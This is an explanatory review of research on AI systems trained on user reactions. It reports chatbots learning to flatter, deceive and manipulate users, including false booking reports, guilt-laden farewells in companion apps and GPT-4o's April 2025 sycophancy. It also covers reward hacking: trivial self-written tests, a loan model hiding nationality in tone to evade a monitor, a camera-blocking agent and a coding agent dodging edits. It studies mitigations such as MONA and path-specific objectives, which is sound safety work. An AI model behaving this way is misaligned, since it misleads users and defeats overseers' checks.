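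The filter failed differently in the therapy and politics settings. The judge identified most of the harmful conversations, and those it missed were much milder than the chatbot's usual output, but the chatbot still became harmful. A plausible explanation is that the more encouraging of the milder replies earned better ratings, so the chatbot learned to be more encouraging than any reply left in its training data. If so, removing every plainly harmful example isn't enough, because training on the ratings of harmless ones can still make a chatbot harmful.

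### Competing for an audience

Williams and colleagues wrote prompts that made their simulated users easy to game. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether deception would also appear if a simulated audience simply chose the message it preferred. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing each of 20 people with different biographies. Training then made the model more likely to produce the message the majority chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's stated thoughts about both messages.

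El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to look for false claims and other harms. The table gives the share of messages with each problem. Where it shows two figures after training, the first is for training on choices alone and the second is for training on choices and thoughts.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
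| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 30.01%, 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45%, 24.97% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% |

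Most of the rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's summary gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them look larger. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The same training made disinformation rarer in Llama's posts, though they still became more popular with the audience.

The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different runs. The sales increase came from the Llama model trained on choices alone, which won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained model and whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the Llama model that also learned from the audience's thoughts. When Qwen was trained on choices alone, its misrepresentation rose by 57% but its sales barely increased. Deception and success were therefore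 less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training of any kind.

The experiment adds a simple route to deception that needs no vulnerable people. The audience saw the messages but not the product descriptions or articles behind them, so inventing a detail carried no penalty. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, a detail missing from the product description. The improvement in sales also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the simulated audience as a guide to what persuades people, but it does not show that the false claims persuaded them.

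### Hearts, goodbyes and refusals

In Meta's experiment with real users, Han and colleagues found that putting more weight on predicted hearts led to more hearts, lower helpfulness scores and more needless goodbyes. The two gains in hearts were 9.7% and 28%. Hearts are so rare that even the 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is only just distinguishable from no change (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7% to 19%).

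In the training data, messages containing "bye" received hearts twice as often as the average message. After training, the chatbot said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and one version answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

This is reward hacking, since the designers wanted better conversations and the chatbot raised its reward by ending them. It is not clear evidence of manipulation, because the chatbot hides nothing from the user by saying a misplaced goodbye. The other main change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks and almost no change in length, which people may simply have liked. But the number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may also be most open to influence,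 so researchers testing for manipulation should look there.

Two weaknesses of the reward model matter more for safety than the goodbyes do. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a message that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, but this helped little, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The safety scores of both heart-trained versions still fell.

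Refusals cause the same problem when users give feedback in words. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on about 186,000 responses from a public collection of chatbot conversations, using each user's next message to judge the response. Users often complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these complaints and correct the labels, which changed about 572 examples, or 0.3% of the data. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%.

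The correction made the model worse at handling harmless requests. It preferred a helpful answer to a needless refusal 72% of the time, compared with 97% for the uncorrected model. A fraction of a percent of the labels determined how the model handled a whole class of requests, much as 2% of users were enough to teach a chatbot to target them. The average quality of user feedback is therefore a poor guide to its safety. The feedback in this collection was quite good on average. The larger of the two reward models was better at picking correct answers over stylistically attractive ones than several much bigger models trained on annotators' comparisons. Discarding all such feedback would also lose this benefit.

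### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first account of the episode.

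The second account, from 2 May, discusses the causes. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases OpenAI saw memory make the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened in general.

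The two accounts differ slightly on how new the practice was. The first describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second presents the reward based on it as new in the update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the second account to mean that OpenAI was doing this for the first time. In comments reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he said that including any thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

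OpenAI's pre-launch checks failed in much the same way as Williams and colleagues' tests. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In the trial with a small group of users, the company looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can rise when a model flatters people. It then gave the favourable user data more weight than the doubts of some expert testers.

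Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even if the user data look good, and to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not commit in either account to dropping thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the reward.

The GPT-4o episode is suggestive evidence about user feedback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback. OpenAI changed several things at once and reversed them all at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no rates of sycophancy with and without the thumbs reward. Han and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of a user reaction much better. However, GPT-4o's sycophancy comes closer to manipulation than needless goodbyes do, because praise that a user takes for an honest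 verdict is more covert than a goodbye. OpenAI described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

### Farewells in companion apps

Rewarding Meta's chatbot for heart reactions taught it to end conversations. A reward for further messages would favour prolonging them, and some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, try to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies for six tactics, including guilt, hints that the user would miss something by leaving, and role-played physical restraint.

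At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. A companion can therefore let users leave without these tactics, but the audit doesn't show why the other five apps used them. Possible causes include training on engagement, character instructions from companies or users that may call for a clingy personality, and the fiction and role-play from which language models learn how lovers talk.

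The team's experiments give further evidence of what training on engagement would reward. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. The most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," led to an average of 3.6 further messages and kept people for 98 seconds. All five manipulative replies increased both measures. Training a chatbot to get more messages would push it strongly towards such replies, even without a long chain of later rewards.

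Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied again, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. These replies fit the definition of manipulation better than anything in Meta's test, because they raise engagement and go against what the person has just said they want.

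Not all of these tactics appear to drive customers away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. After the "one more thing" reply it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye, although people recognised that reply as more manipulative. So if a company rewarded both further messages and continued use of the app, training would probably remove the arm-grabbing and keep the "one more thing" reply. However, the participants were imagining an app they had never used, and might feel differently after many such goodbyes.

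### A coding agent that learns from its users

Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of people using the product. The company reported modest gains, in an account that AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) covered in March. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as a programmer types, also seems to have benefited. Cursor reports that after training on live use, it made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers typed as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with a fifth fewer interruptions.

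Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Besides issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, it started asking users for clarification when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from its edits, and code it did not write could not earn a bad score. The share of responses with edits dropped steeply until the company changed the reward. Needless clarifying questions are harder to spot than needless goodbyes, because careful programmers ask for clarification too, and a user has no way of knowing that a request was already clear enough.

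Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live training than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. This is a fair point about code, which users can run, and it may explain why Cursor's results look better than those of the simulated therapist. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that gives personal advice or reports on a booking the user cannot check. Even in Cursor's own example, users' reactions did not stop the agent from asking needless questions. The company noticed the problem because it was also tracking how often the agent edited code.

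## Shortening the period over which reactions count

The simulated therapist and Cursor's coding agent were rewarded almost immediately, but the simulated recommender had to show several unpopular posts before it was rewarded for polarising a user. A developer can remove this delayed incentive from training by crediting each action only with the rewards that follow soon after it.

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards. The algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives *k* steps after an action by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps later counts for about 35% of an immediate click. The weights shrink but never reach zero, so a developer who wants distant rewards to have no influence has to cut them off after a fixed number of steps. Myopic training cuts off everything after the immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to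 0.

### A worked example of the cut-off

The strong-left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation clicks on an agreeable post with probability 0.4 and on an opposing post with probability 0.1. Suppose that, for a similar user, each opposing post multiplies the probability of clicking on an agreeable post by 1.1, up to a limit of 0.75. Over 30 posts, a recommender that shows only agreeable ones averages 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. One that starts with seven opposing posts averages only 0.7 clicks from those, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on an agreeable post to 0.75. Showing agreeable posts for the remaining 23 then brings an average of 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95.

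Showing an opposing post immediately loses 0.3 of a click. The first such post raises the value of each later agreeable post by 0.04 of a click, so it takes eight later agreeable posts to make up the loss. The table shows what happens if the session, and with it the reward, ends sooner.

| Posts that count | Clicks without steering | Clicks with the best steering plan | Opposing posts in that plan |
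|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 3.62 | 1 |
| 15 | 6.00 | 6.98 | 6 |
| 30 | 12.00 | 17.95 | 7 |

Steering never increases the recommender's total reward in sessions of up to eight posts. From nine posts it does, though at first by very little. The change is more abrupt if the session goes on and the recommender looks a fixed number of posts ahead before each choice. A recommender that looks eight posts ahead never shows an opposing post. One that looks nine ahead shows three before it settles on agreeable posts, and one that looks ten ahead shows six. If the session never ends and later reactions are discounted instead of cut off, steering increases the total discounted reward once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.88. Kasirzadeh and Evans used 0.999.

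The threshold depends on how easily posts change people. If each opposing post multiplied the probability by 1.2, steering would become worthwhile at a horizon of five posts. If each multiplied it by 1.05, the horizon would have to reach 17. Developers rarely know this multiplier for their own users, so they can't be confident that a horizon of six, for example, is short enough. This uncertainty is a reason to shorten the horizon to one.

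The myopic recommender gets a third fewer clicks than the one that steers users. Users would have little reason to mind that, but myopic training also withholds credit from useful actions whose benefits come later. A dull first lesson that makes the next ten easier produces the same pattern as an opposing post, with few clicks at first and more later.

### Replacing later rewards with an overseer's approval

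Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of that foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards, each discounted by γ^k.

MONA drops the sum and puts a second immediate reward in its place:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

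Here r_I is the immediate reward, such as a click, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model and makes the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Because later clicks no longer count, the policy in the example would show an opposing post only if the overseer's approval were at least 0.3 higher for it than for an agreeable one. But an overseer who believed that opposing views broaden people's minds might well prefer opposing posts by that much, and the posts would then unintentionally polarise the user.

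Farquhar and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' causal influence diagrams to prove that ordinary training gives an agent an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. If users' opinions tomorrow belong to a later state, MONA training therefore doesn't reward the system for changing them to get tomorrow's clicks. The incentive to mislead the overseer remains. A model could also pursue long-term plans for reasons other than this reward, for instance because of a "character" that its developers gave it.

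### Tests on code, loans and a camera

MONA's three test environments cover multi-step reward hacking in general, where an early action sets up a later reward that the designers did not intend. None of them contains a user whose opinions can change. Farquhar and colleagues used the same supervision for MONA and ordinary training, and varied only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

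In a programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA received less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

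In a loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than that and almost never set off the monitor, because it conveyed nationality through the summary's tone. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

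The third environment is a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. The researchers could vary the horizon step by step in this environment. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, while a very short horizon combined with inaccurate approval often left it unable to do the task. In another run, they started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. A developer whose system is already in use and manipulative would need a method that can remove learned behavior.

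The programming task comes closest to a recommender's situation, since the model shapes the standard that later determines its reward. The parallel is loose because the model wrote its tests directly, whereas a recommender can change someone's tastes only slowly and with uncertain results. MONA's experiments therefore support the general claim that a short horizon stops training from rewarding multi-step plans, but they don't measure how much manipulation of people this would prevent.

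One of the negative results applies more readily to user reactions. In a variant of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished each application, and the outcome served as the approval. The model learned to pass nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. Likewise, an overseer who approved posts after checking how many later clicks they had led to would again reward steering.

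### The loss of performance under MONA

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next step on, the policy does at least as well as the expert. But MONA misses strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. Their example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, and an overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this loss too great for the systems of the time. They advise developers to rely on monitoring first and keep MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

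*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines MONA with less than ideal approval. In the published data from the camera task, a neural network trained in the ordinary way cheated in 91.5% of episodes. A network trained with MONA and ideal approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. That approval came from a program that had already worked out the right solution. When Heath replaced it with approval that a model had learned from examples, the best version still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

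That figure probably overstates the loss in performance. Heath trained the new versions for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures to too little training. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera first. Heath's learned approval subtracted the predicted probability of cheating, so it needed examples of the cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer cannot recognise it.

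### Flattery and lies within a single step

When a chatbot flatters or misleads a user, the whole path to the reward can fit into one step:

reply → user's belief → rating → reward

Shortening the horizon does not prevent sycophancy in single replies. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of MONA and suggest combining it with better ways of judging each reply.

A chatbot can learn to manipulate users even when training counts only their reaction to a single reply. In Williams and colleagues' therapy and politics conversations with simulated users, the chatbot replied only once, so the training that made it harmful there was strictly myopic.

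The booking and advice conversations had two turns, and training used the average rating over both. A false report of a successful booking pleased the user straight away, so it did not depend on the second turn. Only the advice setting relied on a delayed effect, because the user gave the higher rating after trying the harmful activity. A horizon of one step might have prevented the harm in that setting, but it would have made no difference in therapy or politics, and probably little in booking.

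Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. They saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they concluded that their method did not optimize well enough over so many steps. These exploratory runs come closest to a direct test of whether the horizon affects how much a chatbot manipulates, but they are inconclusive. The case that longer horizons make chatbots more manipulative rests on theory and on simulated recommenders.

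Longer conversations can also help a chatbot manipulate by giving it more information about the user. In one variant of the therapy experiment, the chatbot had no profile of the user, and the opening message gave little sign of whether the user was gameable. The chatbot had difficulty telling the users apart with one turn, but not with two. In another variant, gameable and other users sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Cutting the horizon to one step would not remove this information if conversations could still continue for many turns.

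### Influence that a longer horizon discourages

Some researchers recommend short horizons to prevent manipulation, and others recommend long ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that either can be right. Most models of training score every action with one fixed function. In the paper's model, the score also depends on the person's current state of mind, so the same post can earn a low score today and a high one next week.

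In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one he is shown scores −100 and turns him into a believer, after which each further one scores +100. Converting Bob therefore yields a positive total only if at least three posts count (−100 + 100 + 100). They prove a general version for a simplified world with two states of mind, where the system can cause an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, causing the change is always optimal when rewards count over a long enough period. A short period can also rule out some influence entirely, because training cannot discover a strategy that takes more steps than the period covers.

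With clickbait, shortening the period makes the problem worse. A misleading headline gets more engagement now but lowers engagement later, because the user trusts the system less. A myopic recommender, which counts only immediate engagement, shows clickbait to anyone who still trusts it. If the recommender counts engagement over two steps, the best policy shows real news first and clickbait only in the last step, when there is no later engagement to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

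A longer horizon helps with clickbait because disappointed users click less, so the harm eventually lowers the reward. It doesn't help Bob, who clicks happily once he believes conspiracy theories. Myopic training doesn't help him either if he already believes them when he arrives, because each new one then brings an immediate reward.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and that full myopia may reduce performance unacceptably. They also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic, since one trained on immediate rewards can still end up steering people. Their examples are invented, with scores chosen to make the point, so they show that such cases are possible but not how common they are. On a real platform, a horizon short enough to prevent slow steering may be too short to register the damage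 done by clickbait.

### Training on whole conversations and return visits

Chatbot training has mostly been close to myopic because annotators usually compare single replies, but this is changing. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that spread credit over many turns, including one that learns from preferences between entire conversations and does better than single-reply training in teaching dialogues. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) can optimize for outcomes such as a purchase or a solved customer problem. *DynSess* (2026) trains role-playing characters on a score for the whole session, because a bad early topic can leave the user answering only "ok" or "haha".

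Training on a later score can make a chatbot less harmful when the harm lowers that score. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports simulated five-turn conversations in which a language model played users such as a child or an expert. Some harmful replies got acceptable ratings individually but spoiled the conversation as a whole. The system that did best over the five turns used satisfaction with the full conversation to set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each kind of user.

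A reward for keeping people talking would be more dangerous. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses heavy users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience were also associated with longer conversations. These are correlations, and people drawn to such talk may chat more anyway. But if these messages even partly cause people to keep talking, training for longer conversations would reward a chatbot for declaring its love or claiming to be conscious.

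Companies can also train for return visits without a long horizon, by rewarding an immediate reaction that predicts them. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for this reason, and they considered return visits themselves too hard to model. When the share of replies that a user of Meta's chatbot marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. But the chatbot learned from the reward for hearts to say needless goodbyes, which are unlikely to be why the earlier users had come back.

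*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to a recommender. It looks for behaviour on one day that predicts later use, and finds that saving items and exploring a topic in depth are better predictors than the amount of browsing. The median gap before the next visit was also about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. This is again only a correlation, but it gives developers a reason to reward whatever lengthens a session. A myopic system with such a reward would not plan a sequence of posts to change someone's tastes, but it would still favour any single post that builds a habit.

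Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to lengthen the period and change what developers measure at the end of it. They blame sycophancy on training based only on whether a user likes the next reply, and argue that providers should offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, with measures such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's own goals. They recognise that such outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe, which makes it difficult to work out during training which of many replies deserves the credit.

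The other obstacle is that the assistant may change the person who later judges it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. Trained for her future satisfaction, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, and she eventually becomes truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet. Asking Alice months later whether she has any regrets would not reveal the problem, though a medical check-up might.

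## Removing the reward for changing the user

A short horizon withholds credit for every later reward, including rewards that came from helping the user. A more selective method would count later clicks except those that came from changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that developers can simply borrow such a method from existing safety research. They argue that reinforcement learning fails if the recommender's input includes no record of how earlier recommendations did, because it cannot connect recommendations with their results. But any such record also reflects the user's opinions, so the recommender can increase its reward by changing them.

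Reward tampering occurs when a system alters its own reward function. Several methods that protect against it assume "uninformativity", which means that the hidden quantity the system must not exploit has no effect on what the system observes next. This assumption fails whenever a user's opinions affect a click that the system records.

### Where the dilemma holds

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's main model, the program computes the reward from the recorded state, so deleting clicks from the state also deletes the reward, and the program can't learn anything. But a developer can separate the reward from the state. In an appendix, Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a recommender whose state records only clicks while its reward also counts the time spent reading. If the clicks are deleted from that state, recommendations can still affect the reward by changing the user's opinions.

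Hiding the whole record does not necessarily prevent learning or tampering either. In the two-post example, a recommender that observed only the time of day but was trained on the day's total clicks would still learn to show the angry post in the morning.

The other half of the dilemma also depends on the reward. A recommender with access to every past click still gains nothing from changing a user if the clicks resulting from the change don't count toward its reward. In their conclusion, Kasirzadeh and Evans trace the risk to the combination of an algorithm that learns how a recommendation affects the success of later ones and a definition of success as engagement. Their dilemma therefore applies to reinforcement learning with a reward computed from observed reactions, not to recommenders in general. The designs in this section keep the foresight that myopic training gives up, but change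 what counts as success.

### Reward from a model of the original user

The simplest of these designs comes from Everitt and colleagues. Before training the recommender, the developer trains a separate model of what the user likes. The recommender then earns a reward for the clicks that this model predicts, whatever the user actually clicks. The path to the reward becomes:

posts → predicted clicks → reward

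The user's changed opinions are no longer on the causal path from the recommender's choice of posts to its reward, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has that incentive on predicted clicks, so it still has a reason to find posts that suit the user.

In the two-post example, suppose the calm post leaves the user's opinions unchanged. A model of the original user then predicts a 40% chance of an evening click, regardless of which post came first. The calm post earns 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 and the angry post 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65, so the recommender shows the calm one.

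This works only if the model describes the original user. A model trained on full days of browsing could learn that partisan posts get more clicks after angry ones. It would then predict 50% for the evening and restore the 0.75 that made the angry post worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone, so that its predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts.

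Even an accurate model of users' original preferences protects them only against being changed. It still rewards anything the original user would have clicked or liked, which can include clickbait and flattery. In the booking simulation by Williams and colleagues, users liked the false report of success from the start, so an accurate model would predict a good rating for it.

### Path-specific objectives

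Farquhar, who later led the work on MONA, developed a general version of this idea with Carey and Everitt in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They start by splitting the state of the world into two parts. The "delicate" part contains things that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to decide which beliefs a system is rewarded for producing. Everything else is "robust". Bandwidth is an example, since a platform may know exactly what it wants to pay for it and can reward a system for saving it.

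Political beliefs are delicate because a ranking of them would be unethical or impossible to agree on. Other things are delicate for legal or institutional reasons. A trading system that deliberately moved a market price might break the law, and a system that could influence its own performance score would make the score useless to others.

The method then has four steps.

1. Choose a default action, or a whole default policy, that the designers trust.
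2. Forecast how the delicate part of the state would develop under that default.
3. Calculate the reward for each candidate action with the robust part responding to the action and the delicate part following the forecast.
4. Train the system on this calculated reward.

Let *a* be the candidate action, *ā* the default action and *Z* the delicate state, with *Z_a* and *Z_ā* for the values it would take after each. Ordinary training maximises

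E[U(a, Z_a)],

where U is the total reward. The path-specific objective is

E[U(a, Z_ā)].

The only change is the subscript on *Z*. The action can still raise the reward by any means other than changing the delicate state. When the system makes a series of choices, the calculation also assumes a policy for the later ones.

If the calm post is the default in the two-post example, the objective gives the calm post 0.70 and the angry post 0.65, the same as the model of the original user. If the angry post is the default, the chance of an evening click is 50% whichever post is shown, and the scores are 0.80 for the calm post and 0.75 for the angry one. The default doesn't change the choice here because it adds the same amount to both totals. It would matter if the recommender also chose the evening post, because the default determines whose tastes that post has to suit.

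Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to make the forecast. The most principled is to simulate how users would develop under the trusted policy. A developer who can't do this can use a rule for how people's preferences tend to drift. The crudest option is to assume that the delicate state doesn't change, as in the model of the original user. In all three, the forecast must not depend on the action being evaluated, or the incentive to change the user returns.

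### A blocked path and a drifting audience

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. Under the path-specific objective, the person's position is delicate, so the reward is calculated as if they stayed on the path whatever the agent does. Barging them aside to take the short route then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long route for 1 point.

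A penalty for barging would have worked just as well in such a simple world. But the designers didn't need to write one, which matters when nobody can say what the penalty for shifting a person's politics should be.

The agent also responds to changes it did not plan. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes barged the person into the river by accident. With the person already in the river, it then took the short route, and its average score rose to 1.43 points. A recommender built this way could likewise adapt to a user whose interests had changed, without earning any reward for causing the change.

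The second test was a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks picked articles and earned a point per click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may try to win people's loyalty by serving them well but should not try to alter their tastes. They then scored the networks with the path-specific objective to decide which to replace.

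Preferences drifted less with all three kinds of forecast than under the ordinary score. They drifted slightly less still with the simulated default policy, which here chose articles at random. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. These drawbacks were small, but the method was unusually easy to apply in the simulation because the program stored each user's preferences as numbers, which the researchers could hold exactly fixed.

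The drift also did not stop. Even a recommender that chose at random changed the simulated users' preferences, because users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed their preferences faster, since it showed each user the same topics more often.

### Effects that no experiment can measure

On a real platform, a developer can't look up a user's preferences directly, so they would have to estimate the path-specific reward. Experiments can generally provide this estimate only for effects within a single step, no matter how many users take part.

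Suppose a user clicks on an article about a protest. The click leads them to subscribe to the newspaper and also hardens their views. The designers count the subscription as robust and the views as delicate. Both affect how much the user reads next month. The path-specific objective is how much they would read if their subscription status were what it would be after the click, but their views were what they would be without it. No user can both click and not click, so a randomised trial can measure reading in either case, but not in this combination.

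A simulation can produce the mixture because the program can use one value of the click to calculate the subscription and another to calculate the views. Outside a simulation, developers have to assume how the two conditions would relate, and the experiment cannot confirm those assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues note that weaker assumptions may sometimes be enough to bound the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues' approximations remove the incentive to influence the delicate state even when they are inaccurate, because the system gains nothing from influencing that state if the forecast ignores its actions. A bad forecast does lead to poor service, since the recommender then optimises for an inaccurate picture of the user. Developers also need a correct causal diagram, a way to observe beliefs, and a decision about what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical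 choice.

### Harmful side effects

A system with no incentive to change its users may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues' method is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling.

The two-post example fails this test if the angry post has a 35% chance of a morning click. The path-specific objective then gives it 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the calm post, so the recommender shows the angry post and makes the user more partisan as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar case, in which the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise them. They connect it with Armstrong and Gorman's warning, in the post *counterfactual control incentives*, that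 a system can systematically influence something it has no incentive to influence if that thing is statistically related to the reward.

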